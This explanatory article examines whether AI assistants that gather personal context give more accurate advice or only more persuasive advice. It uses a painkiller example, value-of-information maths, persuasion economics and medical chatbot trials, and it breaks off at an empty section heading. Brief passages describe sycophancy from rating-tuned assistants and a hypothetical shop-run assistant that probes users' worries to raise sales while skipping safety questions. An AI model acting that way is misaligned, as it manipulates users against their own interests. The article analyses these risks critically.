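# Does asking users for personal context make AI advice more accurate or only more persuasive?

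## How personal information enters an assistant's advice

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that generate text in response to text. People ask them factual questions and also seek advice on what to cook, whether to leave a job or how to interpret a blood test. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). A model that receives only the question has to answer as if for an average person, so the companies have built ways for it to get information about the particular user.

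Personal context is information about a particular user that an assistant can draw on, whether the assistant asked for it, remembered it, inferred it or took it from a connected account such as an email inbox. Personalization means changing an answer because of personal context. The assistant may recommend something different, or it may only reword the same recommendation to suit the user better, and the user may have trouble telling which has happened.

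In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) of Google recalls standing in line at a tyre shop and asking Gemini for the tyre size of a 2019 Honda minivan. Gemini also suggested two kinds of tyre, one for daily driving and one for all weather, citing family road trips to Oklahoma that it had found in Google Photos. The road trips may make all-weather tyres the better purchase. But Gemini might have suggested the same tyres to anyone with a minivan, in which case mentioning the trips mainly made the suggestion feel right.

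### Four routes

The simplest way to get personal context is to ask for it, which is called elicitation. OpenAI says it is improving its models' ability to ask for missing context in health conversations. An assistant can also ask questions after giving an answer. In a sample conversation from OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an account of how ChatGPT's memory works, ChatGPT plans a trip to Singapore and then asks for the user's exact free dates and whether the work hotel is fixed. Users who are asked at least know what information the assistant is asking for, and can decline to give it.

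Memory is a less visible source of personal information. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved notes, and a background process now also goes through past chats and keeps an updated summary of the user. Gemini has a similar summary, which users can inspect (Davies, 2026, *Google is upgrading Gemini with Memory summary*), and Anthropic's coding assistant takes notes on users' preferences and feedback (Hornstein, *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*). Users seldom request these notes. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that users had asked for only 4% of 2,050 saved memories in donated ChatGPT data. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) found just under 5% among 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Both teams searched users' messages for phrases such as "remember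 this", so they will have missed some oddly worded requests, but only a great many missed requests would change the finding. Both also studied the older list of saved notes, and the newer background process depends even less on users' requests.

A third route is the profile or intake form, which the user fills in before asking a question. Examples include ChatGPT's custom instructions and the list of conditions, medications and family history that a user can review and edit in OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*. For an experiment on relationship advice, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a much longer form. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that participants took a median of 26 minutes to complete this intake survey, which covered their personality, politics, diet, recent life events and goals. The 992 people in the final analysis then talked to a chatbot on five consecutive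 days. One group's chatbot had a summary of the survey, another's had summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third group's had neither.

Connected accounts give an assistant the most personal information for the least effort. With a user's consent, Gemini can read their Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search history. In November 2026, Google began adding Google Wallet, Drive and chats with Gemini to the sources that its search engine's AI Mode can use (Stein, 2026, *A more tailored Google Search that's uniquely yours*). ChatGPT can connect to medical records and to Apple Health. When OpenAI launched that feature in July 2026, ChatGPT asked permission by default before using the records in an answer. OpenAI's current help page lists the default as "Allow low-risk actions", and users who want to be asked every time have to choose that setting.

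An assistant can combine personal information from several sources. Google says Gemini checks for each prompt whether custom instructions, past chats or connected apps could help with the answer. Someone who has never answered a personal question can still get thoroughly personalized advice.

### From a question to a pill

Suppose a person with back pain asks an assistant which painkiller to take. An anti-inflammatory such as ibuprofen is a common first choice for adults, but it raises the risk of serious bleeding in people who take a blood thinner, a drug that slows clotting. Doctors and pharmacists usually steer those people towards paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States), even though it tends to do less for back pain. The assistant asks whether the user takes a blood thinner, and the user says yes.

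Within one conversation, that answer stays in the text that the model processes before it replies. To be available in later conversations, it has to be stored as text, and rewriting it for storage can change it. In the DeepMind experiment, a second model turned the survey answers into a plain-English portrait. A score of 4 out of 5 for focus became "often stays on task", which loses little. Zaman and Hoque found more serious changes in ChatGPT's saved memories, where questions about passing symptoms had been recorded as ongoing conditions.

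Connected accounts can also introduce errors. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) lists several that Google has seen or expects in Gemini. For example, Gemini may attribute a brother's taste in music to the user because the user bought the concert tickets, or assume the user read a book that they returned the next day. OpenAI warns that a connected medication list may still include a drug the patient has stopped taking. A stored record of a blood thinner might therefore refer to the user's father's prescription, or to a short course the user finished last spring after an operation. Gemini can also miss a record that would help protect the user, such as a pharmacy receipt, because a user's emails and photos often far exceed what it can process at once. Google's system therefore selects the pieces that look relevant, a step Venkatachary calls "context packing".

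If the fact reaches the assistant intact, it can change both the recommendation and the wording. Knowing that the user takes a blood thinner should lead the assistant to recommend paracetamol instead of ibuprofen. If the user has also mentioned liking some reassurance, that doesn't affect which drug is safe, but it can change the tone, the order of the points and how prominently the risks appear.

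The DeepMind researchers instructed their personalized chatbots to use only details relevant to the user's query and goal, and to personalize content, tone or suggestions without announcing what they knew. In one example, the chatbot was to suggest the library as a good quiet place to study without mentioning that the user likes quiet places. This makes the conversation smoother, but it also makes it harder for the user to see which fact shaped the advice. Commercial products try to disclose more. ChatGPT can list the sources behind a personalized answer, though OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* cautions that the list may not show every factor.

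Some personal facts can affect both what an assistant recommends and how it persuades the user to accept it. A fear of side effects, for example, can be a reason to choose differently, because a person who dreads an upset stomach more than a sore back may do better with a heat pack instead of a pill. The assistant can also use that fear to persuade, by calling whatever it was going to recommend anyway "gentle". Assistants do hold facts of this kind. Dash and colleagues classed 52% of the memories they studied as containing psychological information, and one recorded a user's fear of failure in major career decisions.

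The last step belongs to the user, who takes the paracetamol, takes the ibuprofen that was already in the cupboard, or rings a pharmacist.

### Accuracy, persuasion, uptake and satisfaction

Accuracy here means how well a recommendation fits the facts and the user's own goals, judged by a standard other than the user's approval. In medicine, experts can set that standard. OpenAI has physicians write realistic cases and list what a strong response to each should do, then scores its models against those lists. Its tests of ChatGPT's memory are narrower and measure whether the model correctly uses what it has on file, such as by suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, the score for factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8% between 2025 and 2026, and the score for following preferences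 rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. But an assistant can recall that a user takes a blood thinner and still recommend ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding.

Persuasive effect is the change in a person's belief or choice that a message causes, whether or not the message is correct. Isolating that effect requires a comparison, so researchers typically assign people at random to different messages, or to no message, and measure how much their beliefs or choices differ afterward.

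Advice uptake is whether the user accepts or acts on a recommendation. It can be high even when the persuasive effect is zero, for instance if everyone who took the ibuprofen was going to take it anyway. The simplest way to measure uptake is to ask users. Akbulut and colleagues had participants rate, on a seven-point scale, how much they agreed that they would act on the day's advice. This measures intentions, which people do not always carry out. The same experiment ended with a task closer to behaviour. Participants listed uses for a paperclip, earning money for each physically possible one, and could open a box of AI suggestions, some of them impossible. Counting the possible and impossible suggestions that people accepted separates the uptake of good advice from the uptake of bad advice.

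User satisfaction is what people think of the answer or the assistant, and companies constantly measure it through ratings and thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons. Woodward asks Gemini's users to press thumbs-down when an answer gives too much weight to an unrelated personal detail. This should catch mistakes that users can see. But a person who has never heard that ibuprofen and blood thinners are a bad mix has no reason to press the button, and may well like a quick, friendly answer. An assistant tuned to such ratings can become sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters users even when this makes its answers less accurate.

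Advice can be judged for accuracy even when the right answer depends on what the user wants, provided somebody writes down the facts and the user's goals before the assistant gives it. A judge can then work out which options are acceptable for that person, and there may be several. OpenAI's sample conversations include an easy case, in which a user asks what to buy for an underwater camera. With memory on, ChatGPT names a flash trigger for that exact camera, housing and flash, and anyone with the manufacturers' compatibility lists can check it. The Singapore itinerary has no such list, but a stranger could check it against the user's earlier requests for strong air conditioning and quiet dinners.

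The right painkiller depends partly on medical facts and partly on what the person wants. Of two people who take no blood thinner, one may want the most relief to get through a shift while the other would put up with pain to avoid side effects, and a pharmacist could reasonably give them different answers. If they did take a blood thinner, the pharmacist would warn both of them against ibuprofen. It also matters whether people state their goals before or after they get advice, because a persuasive answer can change what they say they wanted all along. On some questions, such as relationship advice, sensible judges would disagree even with a full record of the person's goals. Akbulut and colleagues collected participants' ratings of the chatbot but no outside assessment of its advice, so their results are evidence about uptake and satisfaction, not accuracy.

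People seem to have a rough sense that personal context belongs in questions about goals and tastes. *Personalization in Practice*, by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, asked 1,200 Americans which of 60 questions they would want a chatbot to personalize. Respondents wanted personalization 48% of the time for subjective questions and 34% of the time for objective ones. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it would fail the person with back pain. Whether a drug is dangerous for them is an objective question, but the answer depends on a personal fact, namely which other drugs they take.

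### Better advice, more convincing advice, or both

Asking a personal question may or may not make advice more accurate, and it may or may not make people more likely to follow it, which gives four combinations. In an invented example, 100 people with back pain consult an assistant, and 10 of them take a blood thinner. With no personal context, the assistant recommends ibuprofen to everyone, and 60% follow the advice, whether or not they take a blood thinner. The table compares four assistants that each ask something first. For simplicity, ibuprofen suits the other 90 people, and a reassuring tone raises the share who follow the advice to 80%.

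| The assistant asks about | Accuracy | Uptake | People who take a suitable drug on its advice | People who take a dangerous combination on its advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's home town | No change | No change | 54 | 6 |
| Blood thinners | Rises | No change | 60 | 0 |
| Worries, and then reassures | No change | Rises | 72 | 8 |
| Blood thinners and worries | Rises | Rises | 80 | 0 |

The home-town question has no value of information, since no possible answer would change the choice of drug. In the third row, the reassuring assistant has higher uptake than the one that asked about blood thinners, and it gets a suitable drug to 12 more people. But it also exposes 8 people to a serious bleeding risk, while the other assistant exposes none. Which assistant does more good depends on how badly those 8 might bleed and how much the 12 were suffering, and uptake doesn't measure either.

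Accuracy is how well a recommendation fits a person's situation, and uptake is whether the person follows it. Both can rise together because the reason a recommendation is right can also persuade the person. An assistant that avoided saying anything persuasive would therefore have to leave out its reasons. For example, "You take a blood thinner, and ibuprofen could make you bleed" explains why advice to avoid ibuprofen is right, and it is probably also the most convincing thing the assistant could tell this user.

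The fear of side effects is harder to classify. If it led the assistant to reconsider the options and recommend the heat pack, mentioning it honestly explains the advice. If the assistant would have recommended the same pill to someone without that fear, the fear changed only the wording, and any increase in people following the advice comes from the reassurance. That reassurance may be harmless or even kind to the 90 people who don't take a blood thinner, since some of them would otherwise have put up with pain for no good reason, but the 10 who do take one would get it too.

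## When a personal question is worth asking

An assistant has to decide whether to ask about blood thinners before it knows what the user will answer. Asking takes the user's time and gets them to disclose something about their health, so the answer should be worth more than that. Decision theorists worked out how to check this in the 1960s, by comparing how well the choice is likely to go with the answer and without it:

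*net value of asking = expected utility of choosing after the answer − expected utility of the best choice without it − cost of asking*

Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the user. Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. The value of information is the expected utility with the user's answer minus the expected utility without it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply this formula to AI assistants in *Value of Information*. Their assistant asks a question only if this value is greater than the burden of asking, and otherwise goes ahead with what it knows.

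### The painkiller in numbers

This example uses invented utilities in the formula. Ibuprofen scores 10 for someone who takes no blood thinner and −100 for someone who does. Paracetamol scores 6 for everyone. As before, 10% of the people who ask take a blood thinner, and the assistant can't tell which ones.

If the assistant doesn't ask, recommending ibuprofen to everyone has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1. Paracetamol gives 6, so the assistant should recommend that to everyone. If it does ask, it can recommend ibuprofen to the 90% who say no and paracetamol to the rest, which gives 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. The value of information is therefore 9.6 − 6 = 3.6.

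If only 1% of users take a blood thinner, recommending ibuprofen to everyone has an expected utility of 8.9 and becomes the better default. Asking raises the expected utility to 9.96, so the value of information is 1.06. That gain probably outweighs the five seconds it takes the user to answer a yes-or-no question.

Who benefits from the question depends on how many people take blood thinners. At 10%, the assistant already protects those people without asking, so asking lets it give everyone else a drug that is 4 points better for them. At 1%, asking spares one person in a hundred a loss of 106 points. An assistant that judged questions by how often the answer changes its advice would ask at 10% but not at 1%, where 99 out of 100 answers change nothing, even though the question would still be worth asking for the sake of that one person.

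The value is highest, at nearly 3.9, when about 3.6% of people take a blood thinner, the rate at which the two drugs have equal expected utility. It falls to zero if nobody or everybody takes one.

The assistant in the earlier table recommended ibuprofen to everyone when 10% took a blood thinner, which was a poor choice by these numbers. Adding the question would raise its score from −1 to 9.6, but switching everyone to paracetamol without asking would achieve 7 of those 10.6 points. An experimenter who compares an assistant that asks with a careless one that doesn't will therefore overestimate the benefit of asking.

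The calculation so far assumes that everyone answers correctly. In practice, someone may know their pill as Eliquis without knowing that it is a blood thinner. If one in ten people on blood thinners wrongly says no, asking gives 8.54 instead of 9.6, and the value of information falls to 2.54. If more than about a third wrongly say no, a "no" is too weak a reason to recommend ibuprofen, so the assistant should recommend paracetamol whatever the user says, and the question has no value. Naming a few common blood thinners in the question may help more than adding another question.

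### Learning more without advising better

A popular alternative is to ask the question that is expected to reduce the assistant's uncertainty the most. This expected reduction is called expected information gain, which *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) traces to a 1956 paper by Lindley. Uncertainty here is measured as entropy, usually in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

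If a user is equally likely to come from any of eight towns, learning their home town yields three bits of information. Learning whether they take a blood thinner yields 0.47 bits if 10% of people take one, and 0.08 bits if 1% do. An assistant that chose questions to gain the most information about its users would ask about the town.

Information gain is a good measure when finding something out is the whole task. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses it to choose questions in the game 20 Questions, in which the model has to guess what the other player has in mind. This raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over just prompting the model to play. In one example, the answer is a famous person who is already known to be male and born in the 20th century. "Is this person European?" has a gain of 0.80 bits, because it splits the remaining candidates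 about evenly and has a clear answer for each. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal has a gain of only 0.01 bits, because the model can't predict the answer even for a particular candidate, so hearing it would rule out almost nobody.

Measuring information gain only over facts that bear on the choice of drug would exclude the home town, but it would still ignore how much each fact matters. Suppose half of users prefer tablets and half prefer a liquid, and getting this wrong loses them one point. Asking about this preference gives one bit of information and is worth half a point. At the 1% rate, asking about blood thinners gives a twelfth as much information but is worth about twice as many points.

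*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the value of information becomes the information gain if the formula includes no penalty for asking and its utility is the logarithm of the probability that the assistant gives to the truth about the user. An assistant that maximizes information gain is therefore acting as if its only job were to be sure about the user.

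They also tested two versions of the same system that used different measures. The questions were ambiguous, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has been made several times for film and television, and a simulated user knew which production it meant. With a small Llama model, the value-of-information version reached its best score for correctness, 0.55 out of 1, after an average of 5.6 clarifying questions. The information-gain version asked up to nine and stayed just below 0.54. When the user could correct a wrong answer, the information-gain version had a slightly higher best score (0.58 against 0.57), but it needed 6.9 questions and corrections, compared with 3.6 for the other version. The two were about equally correct, but the value-of-information version asked less. That would matter more for personal questions than for questions about films, because every unnecessary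 personal question gives the company another fact about the user.

### When more information cannot hurt

In the painkiller example, the value of information was never negative, whatever share of people took a blood thinner, because an assistant can ignore a useless answer and recommend what it would have recommended anyway.

In *Comparison of Experiments*, the statistician David Blackwell (1951) proved a much more general result. An experiment here is any source of evidence about an unknown truth, including a question and its answer. Suppose someone could randomly scramble the result of experiment A, without knowing the truth, and get a result just like that of experiment B. Then A is at least as good as B for every decision, because a person who has A can scramble its result and act as they would have acted on B. Blackwell also proved the converse for cases with two possible truths, and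 in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) he gave a proof that also covers experiments with infinitely many outcomes.

Users who don't recognize their own pills scramble the answer. If one in ten users who should answer yes answers no, the answer becomes less useful for choosing a painkiller, and by Blackwell's theorem it can't become more useful for any other decision.

But the theorem doesn't rank most pairs of questions. For example, nobody can produce a person's home town by scrambling their list of medicines, or the list by scrambling the town, so the theorem ranks neither question above the other. Someone planning a train journey still needs to give the town. Whether a personal question is worth asking depends on the choice the user faces, so "it helps us know you better" isn't enough of a reason to ask it.

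The result also depends on demanding assumptions. The decision maker must start from the right probabilities, update them by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence) and then pick the best option. The information must be free. Asking must also change only what the decision maker knows, not the options or their payoffs, an assumption Nguyen-Hien and colleagues state for their own version of the result.

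Personal questions can break all of these assumptions. A language model may fail to ignore an irrelevant detail. A person may feel worse, or close the app, when an assistant asks about depression. A bigger problem is that Blackwell's decision maker gathers the information, makes the choice and lives with the result. When someone asks an assistant about back pain, the assistant gathers the information, but the user takes the pill and lives with its effects.

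### An adviser with other aims

This division of labour is harmless if the assistant serves the user's interests. But a shop might run the assistant and earn more when customers buy ibuprofen.

Economists have studied this kind of advice since the early 1980s as "cheap talk". *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* defines it as communication in which the listener can't verify the information and the speaker loses nothing directly by lying. Users can check an assistant's general claims about ibuprofen against the leaflet in the box, but checking "this is the best choice for someone like you" is much harder, so personalized advice is closer to cheap talk than general advice is.

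*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something a receiver doesn't. The sender sends a message, and then the receiver acts. If their interests differ somewhat, the sender can't credibly report exactly what they know, only which of several ranges it falls in.

Suppose the best dose of a remedy for a user is anywhere between 0 and 10, and a seller knows the best dose but always wants the user to take 1 more. A user who knows the seller wants this won't believe an exact figure. At most, the seller can credibly tell the user whether the best dose is below or above 3. A user who hears "low" takes 1.5, the middle of that range, and one who hears "high" takes 6.5. If the best dose is exactly 3, the seller wants the user to take 4, which is equally far from 1.5 and 6.5, so the seller gains nothing by lying. If the seller wants the user to take at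 least 2.5 more than is best, nothing the seller says can be both credible and informative.

According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender who shares the receiver's interests can reveal everything, while talk between people with directly opposed interests is worth no more than meaningless talk. For cases between these two, Crawford and Sobel show that under certain assumptions the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

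An assistant with mixed motives is likely to get worse personal context as well as give worse advice. A customer who thinks a shop's assistant is asking about their budget in order to quote a price just below it has good reason to be vague or lie.

Advisers can persuade people without lying. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who must honestly report the full result of an investigation but can choose how to investigate. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions. The investigation that gets the most convictions instead points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of these 60 defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts them all, even though she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.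 She makes the right decision in 70 of the 100 cases, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge can't tell the prosecutor anything private before he designs the investigation. An assistant that asks personal questions can get such information before it advises. Suppose that half of judges convict at a 50% probability of guilt and half only at 75%. A prosecutor who can't tell them apart does best with an investigation that satisfies the strict judges, pointing to guilt for the 30 guilty defendants and only 10 innocent ones. Every judge then convicts 40 people and is right 90 times out of 100. If the prosecutor can first ask each judge how sure she needs to be, he gives the lenient ones the weaker investigation. They now convict 60 people and are right only 70 times, so answering honestly has made their decisions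 worse. The strict judges' accuracy doesn't change. The question helps the prosecutor and not the judge, but a shop's AI assistant could ask a customer something very similar ("What would it take for you to feel comfortable buying today?") and sound considerate.

The model's assumptions about the person being persuaded are rather optimistic. The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation, whereas a user seldom sees the instructions a company has given its assistant. The judge is also rational, so she never ends up worse off than she would have been with no information. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that if persuasion systematically harms people in the real world, limited rationality may be part of the reason.

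### What better wording is worth

A reassuring tone isn't evidence of whether the user will bleed, so it shouldn't change a perfectly rational person's choice, but real people may respond to it. In the earlier example, knowing a user's worries and addressing them raised the share who followed the advice from 60% to 80%. The table, which also uses invented numbers, shows how this affects the average user's utility when 10% of users take a blood thinner.

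| The assistant recommends | People who don't follow it take | Average utility at 60% uptake | Average utility at 80% uptake | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen to everyone, without asking about blood thinners | Paracetamol | 1.8 | 0.4 | −1.4 |
| Paracetamol to everyone, without asking about blood thinners | Ibuprofen | 3.2 | 4.6 | +1.4 |
| The right drug for each person, after asking | Paracetamol | 8.16 | 8.88 | +0.72 |
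| The right drug for each person, after asking | Ibuprofen | 5.36 | 7.48 | +2.12 |

In the first two rows, the assistant has the same information about the user's worries and uses it equally well. Paracetamol is 7 points better than ibuprofen for the average user, and the better wording makes an extra 20% of users switch drugs. This raises the average user's score by 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 points if the assistant promotes paracetamol, or lowers it by the same amount if it promotes ibuprofen. If only 1% of users took a blood thinner, ibuprofen would be 2.9 points better on average, and using the better wording to promote it would raise the average score by about 0.6 points.

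The formula for the value of information also works for the shop if we use the shop's utilities instead of the user's. Suppose the shop earns one point for every person who takes ibuprofen, and all 100 of its customers would otherwise take paracetamol. Asking about their worries raises sales from 60 to 80, so it is worth 20 points. Asking about blood thinners is worth nothing, because a shop that cared only about sales would ignore the answer. If asking a question loses the shop even a fraction of a point, such a shop does best to ask about worries but not about medicines. Real shops also have to think about lawsuits and customers who don't come back, which may be enough reason to ask about blood thinners. Still, the questions an assistant asks and the ones it leaves out are some evidence of what its owner wants.

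### How a model chooses the next question

A language model has to estimate how useful each reply would be and how common each circumstance is, such as taking blood thinners. The system built by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues does this by simulating the next step of the conversation. For ambiguous questions, the model first writes five guesses about what the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation so far. It then writes five possible clarifying questions. For each one, it predicts what the user would answer if each guess were true, revises the weights accordingly, drafts a reply and scores it. The estimated value of asking is the average score minus a penalty for the words the user has to read and write. The system asks the best question if this value is higher than the estimated value of replying now.

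Dong and colleagues simulate answers in much the same way, but allow only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, which limits the number of answers to consider. Another approach is to train the model to ask useful questions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes training that hides some of the user's information from the assistant and values an answer by how much it improves the result.

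How useful a question looks depends on the guesses. If none of the five mentions a blood thinner, every simulated answer to a question about blood thinners will be "no", and the question will look worthless. The model might also never propose the question. Generating more candidate questions helps only up to a point. The system in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) can't search every possible question, so it scores up to fifteen at a time.

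The probabilities can also be wrong. Choudhury and colleagues found that models tend to be heavily overconfident about a few possibilities, and that even GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, regularly made guesses that contradicted answers it had already received. They therefore check each guess against the earlier answers and discard those that don't fit. They also point out that a model's probabilities needn't be consistent. Estimating first whether someone takes a blood thinner and then what they would answer can give a different result from estimating them in the reverse order, which couldn't happen with real probabilities.

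A small error in a model's probability estimate can change whether it asks a question. When ibuprofen is the default, asking about blood thinners is worth 106 points times the share of people who take one. If the model estimates that share at one in a thousand when it is really one in a hundred, it will value the question at 0.1 points instead of 1.06 and may not ask it. Dong and colleagues found that probabilities from GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were reasonably accurate when the models were guessing animals but less accurate when they were diagnosing illnesses, where mistakes matter more. Newer models may do better, but users can't see these probabilities, so they can't notice errors in them.

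Simulated users are another weak point. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) notes that a question's information gain depends on how people would really answer it, which the model doesn't know. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked people whether the answers given to their simulated user would have satisfied them, and people agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. But in most of those cases, both were satisfied. When the simulated user rejected an answer, people agreed in only 8 of 18 cases. The system still performed well when the simulated user gave replies like "I don't remember exactly" to one question in five, but that doesn't show whether it would cope with people who are confidently wrong about their medicines.

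These systems also plan only one question ahead. Ibuprofen can harm the kidneys of people who take both a diuretic and a common type of blood-pressure drug. Learning that someone takes one of the two may not be enough to change the recommendation, so a system that values each question separately can rate both questions at zero and ask neither. A pharmacist would cover both drugs by asking what else the person is taking.

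Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, so asking someone's shoe size carries the same penalty as asking whether they have HIV. They call this a simplification and recommend collecting as little data as possible. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, but in a game that mixed guessing animals with diagnosing illnesses, it did badly when the penalty was high. At the highest penalty it scored −0.96, while asking nothing would have scored 0. This is worrying because sensitive personal questions are the ones that deserve a high penalty.

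An assistant can sometimes help without asking a question. If the user can easily correct a wrong answer, it may be best to answer first, and the system of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked fewer questions when corrections were possible. Answering first suits a question about a film much better than one about a drug that might cause bleeding. The assistant can also cover every case in one reply. In the same tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often listed the actors from every version of the film without asking which one the user meant. With some reasoning switched on, its direct answers scored higher than any of the methods that asked, partly because the scoring didn't penalize long answers.

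For back pain, an AI could reply, "Ibuprofen, unless you take a blood thinner such as warfarin or Eliquis, in which case paracetamol." The user gets the right advice without disclosing anything. This works less well when the advice depends on several facts, or when the user skims the reply and misses the exception.

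## Whether asking more questions makes answers more correct

A question can improve advice only if the user gives a useful answer and the assistant uses it well. Researchers have tested this mainly in medicine, where they can compare an assistant's answer with a doctor's diagnosis.

### When users choose what to mention

Most chatbots leave users to decide which facts matter. Andrew Bean of the University of Oxford and colleagues measured how well that works in a randomized study published in *Nature Medicine*. They tested nearly 1,300 people in the UK on ten medical scenarios, from minor symptoms to conditions needing urgent care, according to Digital Watch's *Study questions reliability of AI medical guidance*. Some participants discussed a scenario with a chatbot such as GPT-4o or Llama 3, while a control group used a search engine.

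The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the chatbots, which diagnosed 95% of the conditions, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a summary for American family doctors. When participants talked to the chatbots themselves, the figure was 34%, no better than the control group's.

Good follow-up questions could recover only part of those 61 points. Some participants did leave out crucial facts. In an example from The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a participant reported severe stomach pains but not where the pain was or how often it came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion when the right answer was gallstones. But chatbots also misread details that participants had given them. And asking users more questions wouldn't help when a chatbot named the right condition but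 the participant didn't notice or remember it, which sometimes happened, as the researchers explain in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*.

Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* attributed the chatbots' poor results to how volunteers prompted them. Bean told The Star that the burden shouldn't necessarily fall on users and that chatbots should ask follow-up questions, as doctors do.

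Participants' omissions did less damage to the advice about what to do next. With the full scenario, the chatbots recommended the right management 56% of the time, compared with 44% when participants talked to them. So the advice was wrong nearly half the time even when the chatbots had every fact. Involving a person lowered accuracy by only another 12 points, possibly because many diagnoses call for the same action. Someone with severe stomach pain should see a doctor soon whether the cause is gallstones or an ulcer, so a question that tells the two apart can improve the diagnosis without changing the advice.

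### Five ways to interview a patient

Google has tested Bean's remedy on a much larger group. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned Fitbit users in the United States to one of five chatbots, all built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 people completed at least one conversation about their own symptoms.

The user-led chatbot had instructions to respond as it normally would and stick to health. The other four had to interview the user, asking at most two questions at a time. Two asked the standard questions that medical schools teach about where the symptoms are, when they started, how severe and frequent they are, and what makes them better or worse. They also asked about other medical conditions, risk factors such as family history, and effects on daily life. One used a fixed list, and the other could word the questions its own way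 and skip irrelevant ones. The remaining two chatbots chose their own questions. One gave its best guesses after every answer, and the other waited until the end.

Participants then reported any diagnosis a healthcare provider had given them, and those who hadn't yet seen a provider got a reminder two weeks later. For 517 people, a clinician checked whether the chatbot's list of up to five possible diagnoses included the reported one. Top-5 accuracy is the share of cases in which it did.

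All four interviewing chatbots were more accurate than the user-led one. The two that asked standard questions had a combined accuracy of 75.6%, and the two that chose their own had 71.4%. Breda and colleagues put the average gain from interviewing at 27.34%, which could mean percentage points or a proportion of the user-led score. The user-led chatbot was therefore right about 46% of the time under the first reading, or about 58% under the second.

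The other statistics fit better if the increase is in percentage points. If each chatbot had about a fifth of the 517 cases, a rise from 58% to 73.5% would have a p-value of roughly 0.002, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that large about twice in a thousand tries. Breda and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001, which a rise from 46% would easily give. The groups may have been uneven, so 46% is an estimate, but it is a better one than 58%.

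The gap between standard and self-chosen questions was not statistically significant, but with roughly 200 cases on each side, the study could easily have missed a real difference of five points. The fixed list still did surprisingly well, given how much effort researchers put into systems that calculate the value of each possible question. For everyday symptoms, the list that doctors already use may provide most of the benefit.

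### How much of the gain came from asking

The five chatbots also differed in their instructions for listing diagnoses. The interviewing ones had to finish with exactly five possible diagnoses, while the user-led one only had to list matching conditions. A shorter list is less likely to include the right answer. Across all 1,228 participants with a usable diagnosis, an automatic rater found the right one at the top of the list in 40% of cases and somewhere in the top five in 67%. Cutting every list from five diagnoses to one would therefore lower accuracy by 27 points, about as much as interviewing seems to have raised it. The user-led chatbot was also meant to name several conditions, so the length of its lists probably explains only part of the gap.

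The user-led chatbot also seems to have asked questions, but not very well. In one conversation that clinicians rated as poor, the user typed only "Fatigue". The chatbot asked four questions at once, which none of the interviewing chatbots could do, so this was presumably the user-led one. The user replied "Headache". The chatbot asked five more questions, and the user went back to the fatigue, which had lasted about a year. The chatbot then listed broad groups of possible causes, including thyroid disorders, and recommended seeing a professional. The user's doctor had diagnosed Hashimoto's disease, a thyroid disorder. If this conversation was typical, the experiment compared an organized interview with a disorganized one, and the gain comes partly from asking few enough questions at a time that people answer them.

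In one conversation that clinicians rated highly, the user began by describing an urgent need to pee, pain in the lower abdomen and cloudy urine. Many doctors would suspect a urinary tract infection from that message alone. The chatbot spent several more turns asking how bad the pain was, whether the user had a fever and how the symptoms affected daily life, and then ranked a urinary tract infection as the most likely diagnosis. The user's answers may have helped rule out something worse, but they probably didn't change the top diagnosis. Asking questions can improve accuracy on average across hundreds of conversations even if many of the questions make no difference.

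Dropouts could also have affected the result. Roughly two-thirds of the about 40,000 people who enrolled never completed a conversation, and the researchers gave priority to conversations that ended with a list of diagnoses. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but not necessarily after people leave. If users with vague or confusing symptoms were more likely to abandon a six-turn interview than a free chat, the interviewing chatbots would have had easier cases.

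### What counted as the right diagnosis

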